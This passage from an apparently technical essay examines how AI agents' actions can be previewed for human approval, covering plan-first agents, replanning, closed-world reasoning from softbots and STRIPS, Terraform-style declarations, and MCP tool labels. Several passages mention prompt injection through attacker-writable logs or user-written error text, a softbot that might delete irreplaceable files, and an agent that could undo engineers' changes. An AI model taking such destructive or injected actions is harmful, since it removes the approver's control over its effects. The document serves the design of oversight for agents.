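The rejected plans are more informative about previews. All of them had fixed steps, but roughly half of the runs needed the agent to act on information it would only read along the way. The exact share depends on the trust levels chosen for each tool and on GPT-5.4 nano, the small model that wrote all the plans. Girrens and Wang suggest that future systems could raise a value's trust level after an explicit check. If a person made that check, they would get a partial preview where it matters most, because they would see the account number just before the payment.

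### Replanning after a failure

The agents that plan first differ in what they do when a plan fails. SPA never replans, so if its plan passes the checks, it runs as the approver saw it. Baya replans up to three times. Otani and colleagues tested a method that allows more replanning, in which the agent writes a complete plan, runs it, and replans the remaining steps whenever a tool call fails.

They compared this method with step-by-step planning on 3,044 questions that an agent could answer by querying databases or searching Wikipedia. They found no consistent difference in accuracy, but planning ahead generally used a half to a third as many tokens. On one set of database questions, GPT-5-mini answered 90% correctly with full plans and 91% with step-by-step planning, but full plans used about 21,000 input tokens per question, compared with about 97,000 for step-by-step planning.

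Individual models differed. When several Wikipedia questions came in one request, Qwen3 answered 62% correctly step by step and 52% with full plans. On another set of database questions, Gemini 3 Flash answered 58% correctly step by step and 75% with full plans. It did worse step by step partly because it often repeated a failed call with the same inputs.

All of these tasks are lookups, so a bad first plan wastes some tokens, but the agent can try again without having changed anything. If a plan that involves orders or deletions fails, the next plan has to start from whatever the first one left behind, as the next Terraform run does after a failed apply.

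Otani and colleagues suspect that full plans have a reputation for being brittle because many earlier studies didn't let agents replan. The results of Oota and colleagues are consistent with this, since their unrevised lists were seldom the best method. But replanning brings the results back into the formula. If the plan fails at action *k*, the new plan is

> new plan ~ π(*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₖ, *o*ₖ)

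A step-by-step agent would use the same information at that point. The feature that makes full plans competitive therefore also means that an approved plan can still change.

| Agent | When it plans again | What the model receives when it does |
|---|---|---|
| SPA | never | – |
| Baya | after a failure, up to three times | the old program and restricted error messages |
| Full plans in Otani and colleagues' study | after a failure, up to eight times | all results so far |
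| Step-by-step agent | after every action | all results so far |

Baya's compromise is mainly a security measure. Its error messages may report that a field is missing, but they mustn't repeat anything that a website's users have written. The revised program is still new to an approver. If the first one failed because a shop requires a colour for the headphones, the second one contains a rule for choosing a colour that the approver hasn't seen. A cautious system would ask for approval again after each revision, which in Baya's case means at most four approvals.

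### Requests that leave the steps open

Some requests don't contain enough information to write a program. Chow and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find an email from their boss and "do whatever it says to do". As with the command-file script, the user can list the kinds of request that the agent may carry out, such as booking a meeting, and anything else in the email has to wait.

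The need for exploration is less obvious, because the request may look definite. Piet and colleagues describe a search for a project called "COVID location tracker" that finds nothing because the project's description lacks the word "tracker". A step-by-step agent would see the empty result and try "COVID location". A fixed program can recover from this, or from a user typing "furnture", only if its author anticipated the problem. Piet and colleagues expect step-by-step agents to remain better for exploratory tasks, websites that change often, and work that spans many websites.

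WebArena contains few such difficulties, partly because its designers needed tasks that a computer can mark. Chow and colleagues removed more of them by excluding all 31 multi-website tasks, as well as 42 of the 623 single-website tasks because the request was ambiguous or no agent could reliably complete it. These exclusions are reasonable for a fair comparison, but people do make vague requests and use several websites at once. The finding that no WebArena task needs replanning is therefore weak evidence of how many everyday requests do.

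Piet and colleagues propose three ways to handle a run that meets something unforeseen. The agent can stop and report the problem. It can write a new program using only trustworthy information, such as an error code and the user's explanation. Or, if the user agrees, it can continue step by step with fewer powers, for example by only reading data or by asking for confirmation before each change.

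The last of these could help with the broken payment page. An agent could investigate step by step using only read operations, and then write a fixed program for the repair, such as deleting certain old files or requesting a new certificate. The investigation would need no approval because it changes nothing, and the approver would see the whole repair before it starts. This weakens some of the protection against prompt injection, because the model writes the program after reading logs that an attacker may have been able to write to.

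## Which agent actions can be recast as changes to a declared state?

A fixed program for repairing the payment page lists steps, such as deleting certain old files and requesting a new certificate. The agent could instead declare that those files should be absent and the site should have a valid certificate. A tool could compare that description with the server, work out the steps and show them before acting, as Terraform does. But the tool can do this only inside a closed model, which requires two assumptions that AI researchers were already arguing about in the 1970s.

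### What a closed model takes for granted

The first assumption, which Raymond Reiter named the *closed-world assumption* in 1978, is that any fact missing from the record is false. If an airline's timetable lists no Sunday flight to Oslo, a traveller concludes that there isn't one. Terraform likewise treats any object missing from its state file as nonexistent, so when Grigorev's file was missing, its plan was to create everything.

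The second assumption is about change. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the *frame problem* in 1969. A purely logical description of an action must state everything the action leaves unchanged, as well as what it changes. For example, a command that shares a file with a team doesn't alter the file's text, its name or any other file, and each of these facts needs its own statement. With 50 kinds of action and 200 kinds of fact, that could take 50 × 200 = 10,000 statements, nearly all of them about what stays the same.

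In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson got around this in their planning program STRIPS by adopting a convention. Each action has a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete, and everything on neither list stays the same:

> *s*′ = (*s* − delete(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

Here *s* is the set of facts before action *a*, and *s*′ is the set afterwards. The action's delete and add lists together already form a preview. For the command that shares `report.txt` with a team, the delete list contains "`report.txt` is private" and the add list contains "the team can read `report.txt`".

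If the closed-world assumption is wrong, the tool computes the difference from the wrong starting point, as in Grigorev's case. If the STRIPS convention is wrong, the starting point may be correct, but an effect is missing from the lists, as when a Terraform action calls a cloud function that emails every customer.

### Closing one directory at a time

In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Washington built agents called softbots, short for software robots, for an environment that nobody could describe completely. A softbot took a goal, planned how to reach it, and issued commands to a Unix shell. A later version also used the internet.

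*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) gives the example of a user who wants to send the budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). The softbot may know of one Mitchell there, but it can't conclude that there is only one, because its knowledge of people on the internet is "bound to be radically incomplete". A single command, `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`, lists all the Mitchells at CMU. After running it, the softbot has complete information about which Mitchells are there, though it still knows very little about people in general. If there are several, it asks the user to choose.

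Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, turned this idea into a planner called XII. It keeps one database of facts and a second database of the topics on which those facts are complete. They call the contents of the second *local closed-world information*. Suppose the softbot runs `ls -a`, which lists every file in a directory, on `/tex` and finds `paper.tex` and `proofs.tex`. It records both files, and it also records that it now knows all the files in `/tex`. From then on, it answers questions like this:

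1. If the fact is in the first database, give the stored answer.
2. If it isn't, but the second database covers the topic, answer "false".
3. Otherwise, answer "unknown".

So `notes.tex` is definitely not in `/tex`, but it might be in `/papers`, which the softbot hasn't looked at.

The softbot can also lose this kind of knowledge. If it knows the length of every file in `/papers` and then compresses one of them, it no longer knows all the lengths. Moving a file of unknown length into the directory has the same effect, but moving a file out does not.

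The second database saved work because without it the softbot couldn't tell when it had looked everywhere. On 22 problems of finding and moving files, local closed-world information cut the steps executed from 724 to 55 and computing time from 966 seconds to 109. Nine of those problems had no solution, and without the information the softbot kept searching. On a second set of 14 problems, all with solutions, the saving was smaller, from 140 steps to 55. A later paper, *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni et al., 1997), reported that one closed-world inference took about two milliseconds.

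This solves half the problem of previews. If a user asks the softbot to print all the files in `/papers`, it first runs `ls -a`, then plans one print command for each file it found. Someone could stop it before it printed anything and read an exact list of those commands. The softbot didn't stop there, because its planner, XII, mixes planning with execution. The list would also be reliable only if nobody else was changing the directory. Golden and colleagues assumed that the world changes more slowly than the softbot plans and acts, although in practice they gave the softbot's beliefs expiry dates.

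Local closed-world information completes the description of the starting state, but it doesn't limit what the commands will do. Etzioni and Weld worried about this. If a user asks the softbot to get disk use below 90%, their planner guarantees that its plan reaches the goal, but the plan could do so by deleting irreplaceable files. They wanted a softbot that would refuse to make destructive changes and tidy up after itself, but they hadn't yet implemented this in 1994.

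### A test for recasting an action

"Disk use is below 90%" and "the directory `/tmp/cache` is empty" both describe a desired state. A tool can preview the second by listing the files in the directory and proposing to delete each one. The first doesn't specify what to delete, so a person or program has to choose, and an approver wants to see that choice.

Four questions separate the actions that a tool can preview by comparing states from those that it can't:

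1. *Readable*: can a tool read the result before and after the action?
2. *Typed*: does the schema have a type for the result, with operations that create, update and delete it?
3. *Repeatable*: once the result exists, does repeating the action change nothing?
4. *Contained*: do the effects that count stay inside the model?

The first three are mostly about engineering, and developers can often turn a "no" into a "yes". The answer to the fourth depends on who is asking, because people care about different effects. Here is how eight common agent actions do:

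| Action | Possible declaration | Readable | Typed | Repeatable | Contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | this file has this text | yes | yes | yes | usually |
| Changing a permission | Ana can read this folder | yes | yes | yes | not what Ana copies |
| Updating a record | customer 12 has this address | yes | yes | yes | unless the update triggers other jobs |
| Creating a calendar invitation | event E exists with these guests | yes | yes | if E has a fixed identifier | not the notices to guests, or their answers |
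| Sending an email | message M is in the sent folder | yes | yes | if M has a fixed identifier | no |
| Paying | payment P of $40 to this account exists | yes | yes | if the payment service recognizes P | no |
| Searching the web | none | only by searching | no | yes, though the results may differ | mostly |
| Negotiating | a signed contract at $40 or less exists | yes | no operation creates it | no | no |

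An agent that edits a file can preview its changes almost as fully as Terraform can, but the preview doesn't cover how other programs react to the file. For example, a web server might reload its settings whenever someone saves them.

A tool can preview both granting and withdrawing permissions, but withdrawing Ana's access to a folder doesn't remove the copies she made while she had it. An approver who reads "Ana can no longer read this folder" could easily assume that she no longer has any of its contents.

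Guests change a calendar invitation after the agent has created it. Their answers appear in the event, and a poorly designed tool would treat them as drift and try to remove them. The sensible solution is to leave whatever somebody else controls out of the declaration, as Kubernetes users do with the replica count when an autoscaler sets it.

Developers can address the third question for payments. If an agent sends "pay $40" twice, it pays $80. If the agent gives the payment an identifier and the service refuses to process the same identifier twice, repeating the request has no further effect. The identifier doesn't help with the fourth question, because deleting the declaration can't bring the money back. A refund is a new payment that somebody else has to make.

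A web search has no desired state. The agent wants information and changes almost nothing, so an approver seldom needs a preview of the search. The next action is harder to preview because it depends on the results. In *ActionEngine*, Zhong, Faisal and colleagues (2026) built a web agent that maps a website's operations and then plans whole tasks at once, but they found that tasks with unpredictable search results were still hard to plan completely in advance.

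Negotiation can't be recast this way either, though for a different reason. A company can declare that it wants a signed contract at $40 or less, and a tool can check whether one exists. But no operation can create one, because the other side has to agree. The declaration sets the agent's goal, but an approver can't tell from it what the agent will offer, concede or reveal along the way.

An action can be impossible to recast as a change to a declared state even if its steps are easy to specify in advance. Most WebArena tasks could be written as static programs, but a static program can still include such actions, like sending an email or placing an order.

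### An email as a declared resource

Email is a useful borderline case because it passes three of the questions. Suppose somebody writes a Terraform provider for mailboxes, and an agent uses it to write to Tom, a customer:

```
resource "mailbox_sent_message" "renewal" {
  message_id = "renewal-0412"
  to         = "tom@example.com"
  subject    = "Contract renewal"
  body       = "We can renew at $40 per user. Does that suit you?"
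}
```

The declared state is that message `renewal-0412` is in the sent folder. The provider reads the folder, doesn't find the message, and plans to create it. The plan contains the recipient, the subject and the full text. Terraform's contract requires a successful apply to end with exactly those values, so this preview is as exact as a preview can be.

The trouble starts when the declaration or the folder changes afterwards:

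| What happens | What the plan shows | What Tom gets |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 1 to add | the message |
| Second run, nothing has changed | no changes | nothing |
| The agent corrects a typo in the text | 1 to replace | a second message, and he still has the first |
| A colleague empties the sent folder | 1 to add | the same message again |
| The agent deletes the declaration | 1 to destroy | nothing, and he keeps his copy |

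Every entry in the middle column describes the sent folder correctly, but the last three are misleading about the effect on Tom. A sent email can't be edited, so correcting a typo means deleting the sender's copy and sending another email. "1 to destroy" is worse, because it seems to take the email back but only deletes the sender's copy. A provider could print a warning, like HashiCorp's sample warning for objects that the cloud can't delete.

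The row about the emptied folder shows a small version of Grigorev's first mistake. The provider treats the sent folder as a complete record of what the company has sent. Once somebody empties the folder, that closed-world assumption is false, and the plan lists everything to be sent again. The provider could avoid this by keeping its own permanent list of identifiers.

The sent folder shows only that the message left. When a user asked the softbot to send the budget memos, it translated the request into a goal called `delivered.to`, which is closer to what the user wants. But delivery is harder to check, because the mailbox belongs to the recipient.

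It makes more sense to treat Tom's reply as part of the next prior state than as a `reply` attribute marked "known after apply". An apply must end with no unknown values, so with that attribute Terraform would have to wait for Tom to answer, and he might never do so. Instead, the agent reads the inbox, finds that Tom wants to pay $35, and writes a new declaration for the next message. The approver gets an exact preview of each message but not of the whole conversation, because nobody can know at the first approval how many more messages there will be.

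Recasting an email as a declared state helps less than it seems to, because an outbox that holds messages until somebody approves them, like the one in Cordon, shows the same recipient and text. The declaration adds some protection against sending the message twice, but it also brings in the words "replace" and "destroy", which are meaningful for servers but mean very little for an email.

### Agents that edit infrastructure declarations

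Agents can already recast infrastructure actions as changes to a declared state, because developers have written the schemas. An agent that needs to enlarge a database can call the cloud provider's API directly, or it can change one line in a Terraform file and let Terraform plan the change.

The second way doesn't require the agent to know its steps in advance. It can read files, try an edit, run a check and choose each action based on the last result. Its edits change only text, not anything in the cloud. When the agent finishes, the text is a declaration from which Terraform can compute an exact plan, regardless of the steps the agent took to write it.

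Whether agents are any good at this is a separate matter. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, compared four agents that managed virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud. One wrote Python programs with Azure's software development kit (SDK), one used the command line, one wrote Terraform files, and one clicked through the web console. The table gives the share of tasks that succeeded and the average number of steps:

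| Agent | Creating machines | Changing machines | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python SDK | 67%, 4.5 steps | 67%, 2 steps | 80%, 1.25 steps |
| Command line | 100%, 1.6 steps | 67%, 3 steps | 80%, 1 step |
| Terraform | 100%, 2 steps | 33%, 5 steps | 40%, 2.5 steps |
| Web console | 33%, 46 steps | 67%, 20 steps | 100%, 2.75 steps |

Terraform's 33% for changes weakens the case for having agents work through declarations, but it comes from only three tasks. The researchers attribute it to the model's limited context window, which couldn't hold the full record of the cloud's state. The models were from the GPT-4 generation, and current ones can read far more at once.

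The Terraform agent did better than the others on the hardest change, turning a standard machine into a "spot" machine, a cheaper kind that Azure can reclaim. Azure can't convert an existing machine, so the other three agents had to save the machine's image, destroy the machine and build a new one. They failed at saving the image. In Terraform, the agent changes one attribute and Terraform handles the rest. An approver most needs a plan in this case, because a user might well assume that such a small edit leaves the machine running.

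Declarations were a poor fit for monitoring. Finding out which disks were attached took one step with the SDK or the command line and eight with Terraform. But reads need no preview, so an agent could inspect resources with the command line and use Terraform only for changes. Yang and colleagues likewise expect future agents to combine interfaces, and they propose locks and transactions to keep operations through different interfaces from interfering with each other.

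*SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova and colleagues) tested editing with 100 tasks from 34 CDK codebases. Each task included an average of about ten files and an instruction, such as adding a route to a web interface. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 34% of the tasks on the first attempt. When models could try once more after seeing the error messages and test results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also given documentation, reached 65%. These gains may overstate the models' ability, because the messages sometimes contained the exact values that the tests expected.

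All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date as a measure of what agents can do, but the kinds of mistake are more informative. Between 40% and 85% of each model's errors were syntax errors, mostly wrong property names. These usually don't reach an approver, because the code fails before there is a template to preview. Another 5% to 30% were logical errors, in which the code was valid but didn't do what the instruction asked. An exact preview will include such a mistake, but somebody has to notice it.

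Agents can misread previews too. In their work on NSync, Yang and colleagues asked an ordinary Claude agent to update Terraform files after engineers had changed cloud resources by hand. The agent relied on the raw output of `terraform plan`, which filled its context with irrelevant detail. The plan was correct, but the agent sometimes concluded that it should apply the existing configuration, which would have undone the engineers' work. NSync instead gives its agent a short report on the resources that have drifted. On one project, removing that report lowered the rate of success within three attempts from 98% to 60%.

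### The price in coverage and in speed

An agent restricted to declarations can do only what the schemas cover. When Yang and colleagues did their comparison, for example, Azure's dashboard of outages and maintenance was available only in the web console. Other features exist in the cloud before the schema covers them. When the schema doesn't cover an action, the agent must either give up or act without a declaration.

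Changing the live system directly is often reasonable, as with urgent fixes during an outage. NSync can update the files afterwards, but the updated declaration only records a change that has already happened, so the team gets no preview of it.

After a repair, the plan can show no changes even if the repair was incomplete. This happens, for example, when an engineer has built a server by hand and NSync fails to add it to the configuration. The researchers could catch such omissions in their tests because they had created the drift themselves and had a full record of it, which a company doesn't have.

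There are two ways to find what Terraform can't detect, each corresponding to a different kind of local closed-world knowledge. Some commercial tools scan the whole cloud for unmanaged resources, much as `ls -a` lists a whole directory. A cloud has many regions and resource types, so scanning it takes constant requests, and the inventory may be out of date by the time the scan ends. NSync instead uses the audit log, which records every change to the infrastructure, however it was made. The log provides complete knowledge of recent changes without an inventory of everything that exists, but it is noisy. In the largest test project, which had 1,930 resources, a typical log held about 3,700 events, only about eight of which had changed anything.

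### Declaring the agent and labelling its tools

Some recent work calls agents themselves "declarative" and compares them with Terraform and Kubernetes, but this is different from recasting an agent's actions as changes to a declared state. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent in a structured file that lists its tools, memory, limits and output format. In its example, an agent that reviews proposed code changes may fetch a change and post a comment, and it has at most ten steps.

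A file like this lets an approver review changes to the agent's tools. If a colleague gives the agent a third tool that merges code into the main version, the difference is one added line, and the approver can refuse it. The file also gives an over-approximation of what the agent can do. With only those two tools, for example, it can't merge anything. But the file doesn't contain the comments that the agent will post. The example sets the agent to run in the step-by-step ReAct pattern, so it chooses its actions as it runs. The file declares only the agent's configuration, which doesn't make the effects of those actions any easier to predict.

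Cao and colleagues connect agents to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. Since March 2025, the protocol has let a tool's developer attach four labels that come close to the questions in the test:

| Label | What "true" means | If the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | the tool may delete or overwrite things | true |
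| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool deals with an open-ended outside world, as a web search does | true |

Software that follows the defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that may destroy things, act twice if called twice, and reach outside the system.

The labels are only hints. The specification warns that they may not describe a tool's behaviour faithfully, and it tells client software not to trust them unless it trusts the server that supplies the tool. If a developer labels a tool as read-only but it deletes old mail, the protocol doesn't detect the mistake, and an assistant that skips confirmation for read-only tools would delete the mail without asking. Kubernetes has the same weakness when developers wrongly declare that their webhooks have no side effects.

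The labels also apply to a whole tool, not to each call. A tool that runs database commands can look up one customer or delete all of them, so an honest developer has to label it for the worst case. That label is reasonable for deciding when to ask the user, but it gives the user no information about the command the agent is about to run.

Even correct labels wouldn't produce a preview, because they don't describe the new state. They can indicate only that a call will change something and whether repeating it is safe. Terraform can check whether a provider followed its plan because the plan contains values to compare with the outcome. Developers of tools that edit files, permissions or records could supply such values for a client to check after the call. For a tool that sends email, the client could check only that the message is in the sent folder.
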